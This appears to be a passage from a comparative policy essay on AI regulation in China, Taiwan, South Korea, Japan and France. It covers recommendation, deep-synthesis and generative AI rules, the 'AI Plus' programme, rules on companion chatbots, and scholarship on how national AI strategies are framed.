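China's recommendation rules, which appear in full in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), let customers of a food delivery app delete the tags it uses to target them. The company may not charge customers unreasonably more because their habits suggest they never compare prices. It must also protect couriers' pay and rest when its software assigns deliveries. But if the app has a news feed, the company must "vigorously" present information that fits mainstream values, and it may not carry news from outlets the state hasn't approved.

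DigiChina notes that officials dropped a draft ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" before the rules took effect. They added protection for older users and bans on algorithmic fake news and on using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour. A year and a half later, the generative AI rules introduced a duty to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, faith, sex, age, profession, health and other traits.

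China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) regulate synthetic media, such as cloned voices and swapped faces. A company that offers face-swapping must tell its users to get separate consent from the person whose face they edit. It must put a hidden mark on the result, and add a visible label if the result could mislead the public. Nobody may remove either. South Korea's labelling duty took effect three years after China's. Chinese companies must also verify each user's identity and review users' inputs and the results. These checks help victims of fake videos identify the makers, and also help the police identify people who make satirical videos of officials.

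Under all three sets of rules, companies must file details of their algorithms with the regulator and undergo a security assessment if their services have "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization". This test depends on influence over the public, whereas South Korea's high-impact category depends on possible harm to people. As worded, the test would cover a popular video app but not a hospital program that decides which patients a doctor sees first, even though its mistakes could kill someone. In practice, officials applied the test broadly. Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023) counts 41 providers on a June 2023 list, including the delivery company Meituan, which was listed for a customer service algorithm.

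Another gap is in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply only to services for the public in mainland China. An employer that ranks job applicants with its own generative model is not bound by the measures' ban on discrimination, much as a South Korean bank might avoid the AI Basic Act by building a loan model in-house. A laboratory that tests a dangerous model without releasing it is also exempt. Limiting the rules to public services makes sense if the main worry is what the public will read, but a model can escape its developer's control before release.

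China's fines are small. A company that breaks certain recommendation rules pays between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (up to roughly $14,000), and only if the case is grave or the company refuses to correct the problem. The maximum is lower than South Korea's, though older Chinese laws take precedence where they set their own penalties. The generative AI rules contain no fines and refer to those laws. Companies have more to fear from the power to suspend a service, because suspension stops the service's revenue.

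### Why China regulated first

China's binding rules show that an industrial framing does not always lead to soft law. The best explanation for these rules is that the agency that wrote them, the CAC, already policed online content and could build on laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. It extended this work to algorithms when they began to select news and, later, to write text. In South Korea, the science ministry, which promotes the industry, drafted most AI policy, and in Japan three ministries competed to publish guidelines. These differences between agencies fit the weak-effect hypothesis.

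However, the rules would probably look much the same if they had followed from the State Council's vision of AI as a means of keeping order. China's framing of AI included stability as well as growth from the start. The rules alone are not enough to establish whether this vision shaped the regulator's work or the regulator would have done the same without it.

Information control doesn't explain all of the provisions, since those on couriers' rest and shoppers' prices have little to do with censorship. The provisions on workers and pricing carry no fines of their own, but neither do those on mainstream values, so the penalties are not evidence that officials took the social protections less seriously.

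### "AI Plus" and the companion rules

In August 2025 the Chinese government began a new growth programme, "AI Plus". The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The targets do not measure whether people are better off. Two of the programme's later items call for AI legislation, better security assessments, and systems for risk warning and emergency response, and name hallucinations (false output presented as fact) and biased algorithms as risks. The State Council also wants governance to be "agile", a word the World Economic Forum had promoted since 2018.

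In the programme, the State Council particularly encourages companies to develop AI companionship apps and "emotional consumption", and it describes AI as a source of comfort. Four months later, the CAC published draft rules on addiction and psychological harm from such products. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, regards the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, from controlling content to addressing a wider range of social risks. Five agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the authorities were concerned about emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users.

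Absorption explains these rules poorly. Data leaks may drive customers away, but a lonely teenager who depends on a chatbot will keep using it. If officials had cared only about adoption, they would have had little reason to act, and dependency could have helped them reach their 90% target. They promoted and restricted the same product within a year, which suggests that a growth programme doesn't have to crowd out protection when another part of the government has the power to impose it.

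*Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, an industrial follow-up, also combines promotion with safety. It includes a plan to select 1,000 benchmark companies and a promise to strengthen "safety and security governance". CSET's translators used two English words because the Chinese term, *anquan*, covers protection from both accidents and deliberate harm. A Chinese official who asks for "safe" AI may therefore mean robots that don't injure workers or chatbots that don't criticise the government.

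Enforcement in China increased in 2026, mainly because of labelling duties and new sector-specific rules, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). That year, South Korea's science ministry was instead suspending most investigations under the country's AI law. Chinese authorities also began building a safety benchmark for large models to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026).

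Chinese officials took up frontier safety later than content regulation, but not much later than their neighbours did. Bangkokbiznews' *China Looks Ahead to the Day AI Escapes Control* (2026) dates their first framework for loss of control to 2024, with more detail in 2025 and rules for AI agents in 2026. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that policymakers there largely regard AI as powerful but governable. In November 2026 officials were preparing safety standards to cover AI from development to deployment, according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which gives no timetable. Such standards could close the gap for unreleased models. Frontier safety entered official policy in China, Japan and South Korea within about two years, under three different slogans, so the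 summits and the models themselves probably mattered more than the slogans.

### Taiwan's basic law

Taiwan resembles South Korea and Japan more closely than China does. It is a democracy with a history of state-led industrial growth, and its economy depends on exporting technology, above all chips. Its legislature passed an AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, a year after South Korea's and seven months after Japan's.

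Taiwan's Act mainly binds the government and does not itself set fines for companies. Legislators set out seven principles, including human autonomy, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability, and put the National Science and Technology Council in charge. The Ministry of Digital Affairs must develop a way to classify AI risks that is compatible with international practice, and other ministries can then write rules for their own fields. The government must review existing laws and change those that don't fit the Act.

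If a Taiwanese bank's software unfairly rejects a loan applicant, she can't ask for a penalty under Taiwan's AI Act. She has to rely on older laws, such as the personal data law, or wait for the financial regulator to write a binding rule. In South Korea she might be able to point to a duty the bank had broken. Taiwan's law resembles Japan's 2025 Act in its lack of penalties and South Korea's law in treating some uses of AI as riskier than others.

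This result fits the marginalisation hypothesis, since Taiwan, a technology exporter, chose a law without penalties. It fits the weak-effect hypothesis equally well, because a basic law in Taiwan often sets principles and leaves the details to later statutes. The ministries' later rules will be better evidence. If the finance and health ministries write binding duties within a few years, the Act will have been a first step towards hard law. If they issue only guidelines, Taiwan will have repeated Japan's experience of the 2010s.

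### One story in four countries

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared how China, the United States, France and Germany justified their AI plans. They chose these countries as leading players in AI and closely read 14 official documents, mostly from 2017 to 2020. They grouped the recurring themes, then examined how these formed a story.

All four governments told much the same story:

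- AI is coming whatever anyone does, either as a break with the past or as the next step in a glorious history.
- Countries must adopt it, because their prosperity and security depend on keeping up with competitors.
- Its effects are uncertain, so the country needs strong leadership to secure the benefits and limit the dangers.

Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the last step doesn't fit well with the first. If nobody can stop or redirect AI, leaders can do little to shape it. The story is still useful to politicians because it makes adoption look unavoidable and their leadership look indispensable. This resembles Schiølin's future essentialism, but it appears in countries that mostly didn't organise their policy around the Davos slogan of a fourth industrial revolution. Governments can therefore create the same sense of urgency without that slogan.

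The four governments promised very different societies. German officials linked AI to manufacturing and constitutional values, while American officials linked it to free markets and patriotism. The Chinese papers described a society in which connected systems monitor people and adjust their behaviour, and used "Industry 4.0" as one buzzword among several. French officials promised AI for humanity, especially in health care and clean transport, and President Emmanuel Macron warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control. The expert report behind the French strategy also recommended using the country's economic strengths, so France combined humane language with industrial aims, as Germany, South Korea and Japan had.

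Bareis and Katzenbach deliberately focused on how governments argued and gave less attention to their funding and rules, which greatly limits what the study can show about how framing affects policy. They suggest that strategies can lock a country into one path because money and reputations come to depend on the promises. That is plausible, but 14 documents can't show that it happened. The documents also differ in kind. The French ones include a presidential speech, which is bound to sound grander than the paper on technical standards among the Chinese ones.

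In their study of European strategies, which built on this work, Bucher and colleagues also watched three committees draft strategies over six months and interviewed three people. They found that drafters chose their language deliberately and wrote for the public as well as for other officials, so the persuasive tone doesn't come from translation or bureaucratic habit.

### South Korea and France

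Jongheon Kim argued in 2021 that South Korean elites used the Fourth Industrial Revolution to revive the developmental state. *Traveling AI‐essentialism and national AI strategies* (Kim, 2023) compares the South Korean and French strategies to test the importance of national history. Kim uses "AI-essentialism" for the shared way of talking about AI that spread between countries during the preceding decade. It presents AI's development as natural, which lets political and industrial leaders justify more investment.

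Kim then traces how each country thought about information technology in the twentieth century. In South Korea the main idea was "technological developmentalism", the belief that technology would make the country rich. In France it was "the American challenge", named after a 1967 bestseller in which Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber warned that American companies were taking over European industry. Kim attributes the difference to the two countries' successes and failures in the second half of the century. South Korea had caught up through electronics, so its leaders could present AI as a way to continue that success. French leaders had more reason to present it as another contest with American companies. Kim finds that both governments borrowed the same arguments for AI but chose different measures that fit these older ideas.

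Kim's argument makes the Davos slogan less important and framing in general more important. If Kim is right, the South Korean government would have described AI as a chance to catch up and overtake even if it had never heard of Schwab. But a historical explanation like this is hard to disprove, because a researcher who already knows what each government did can usually find an older idea that matches it. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers could use the older ideas to predict a measure that nobody had yet examined.

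France is also a poor guide to how a different framing affects the law. Its binding AI rules come from the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply in stages in February 2025, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The French government didn't write that law alone and tried to soften it. In November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in asking for self-regulation instead of binding rules for foundation models. Five years of humanist language hadn't stopped the French government from protecting its AI companies, so a similar framing might not have given South Korea or Japan earlier rules.

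### Few countries, many differences

China has combined industrial promotion with binding rules, which shows that governments can do both. The industrial framing could still have delayed rules in Seoul and Tokyo, where, unlike in China, no powerful internet censor was pressing for them.

Measuring that delay would require two countries that differed only in the framing. China regulated sooner than South Korea, but any of the many differences between them, including their party systems, courts, press and market size, might explain why. Taiwan is a closer match, but its legislators could already study the South Korean and Japanese laws when they passed their own. Several explanations will always fit a comparison of so few governments that differ in so many ways.

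The governments also influenced each other. China justified its 2017 plan by pointing to the AI strategies of developed countries, and South Korean officials listed Chinese and Japanese ethics principles in their strategy. If four governments tell the same story, they may have reached it separately or copied it from one another. If they copied it, they are closer to one case than to four independent ones.

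A more basic problem is that all these governments wanted growth from AI. The comparisons can show what happens when a government replaces "Fourth Industrial Revolution" with "AI Plus" or "AI for humanity", but not what a government that didn't frame AI in terms of growth would have done. Prabhakar and colleagues are similarly careful in comparing the policies of eight jurisdictions, including China, Japan and South Korea. They chose the eight to cover different approaches, so the group isn't representative, and they score the policies as written without estimating how well they are enforced.

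Comparing responses to a single harm would remove some of these difficulties. Companion chatbots are a good candidate because both South Korea and China have had to deal with them. When the South Korean regulator dealt with the chatbot Lee Luda in 2021, it had no rule on chatbots' effects on users' emotions. China wrote rules on emotional dependency five years later, after many more people had started using such products. The time gap still complicates the comparison, but the question is narrow enough for a researcher to check which agency acted, what law it used and whether users were safer afterwards.
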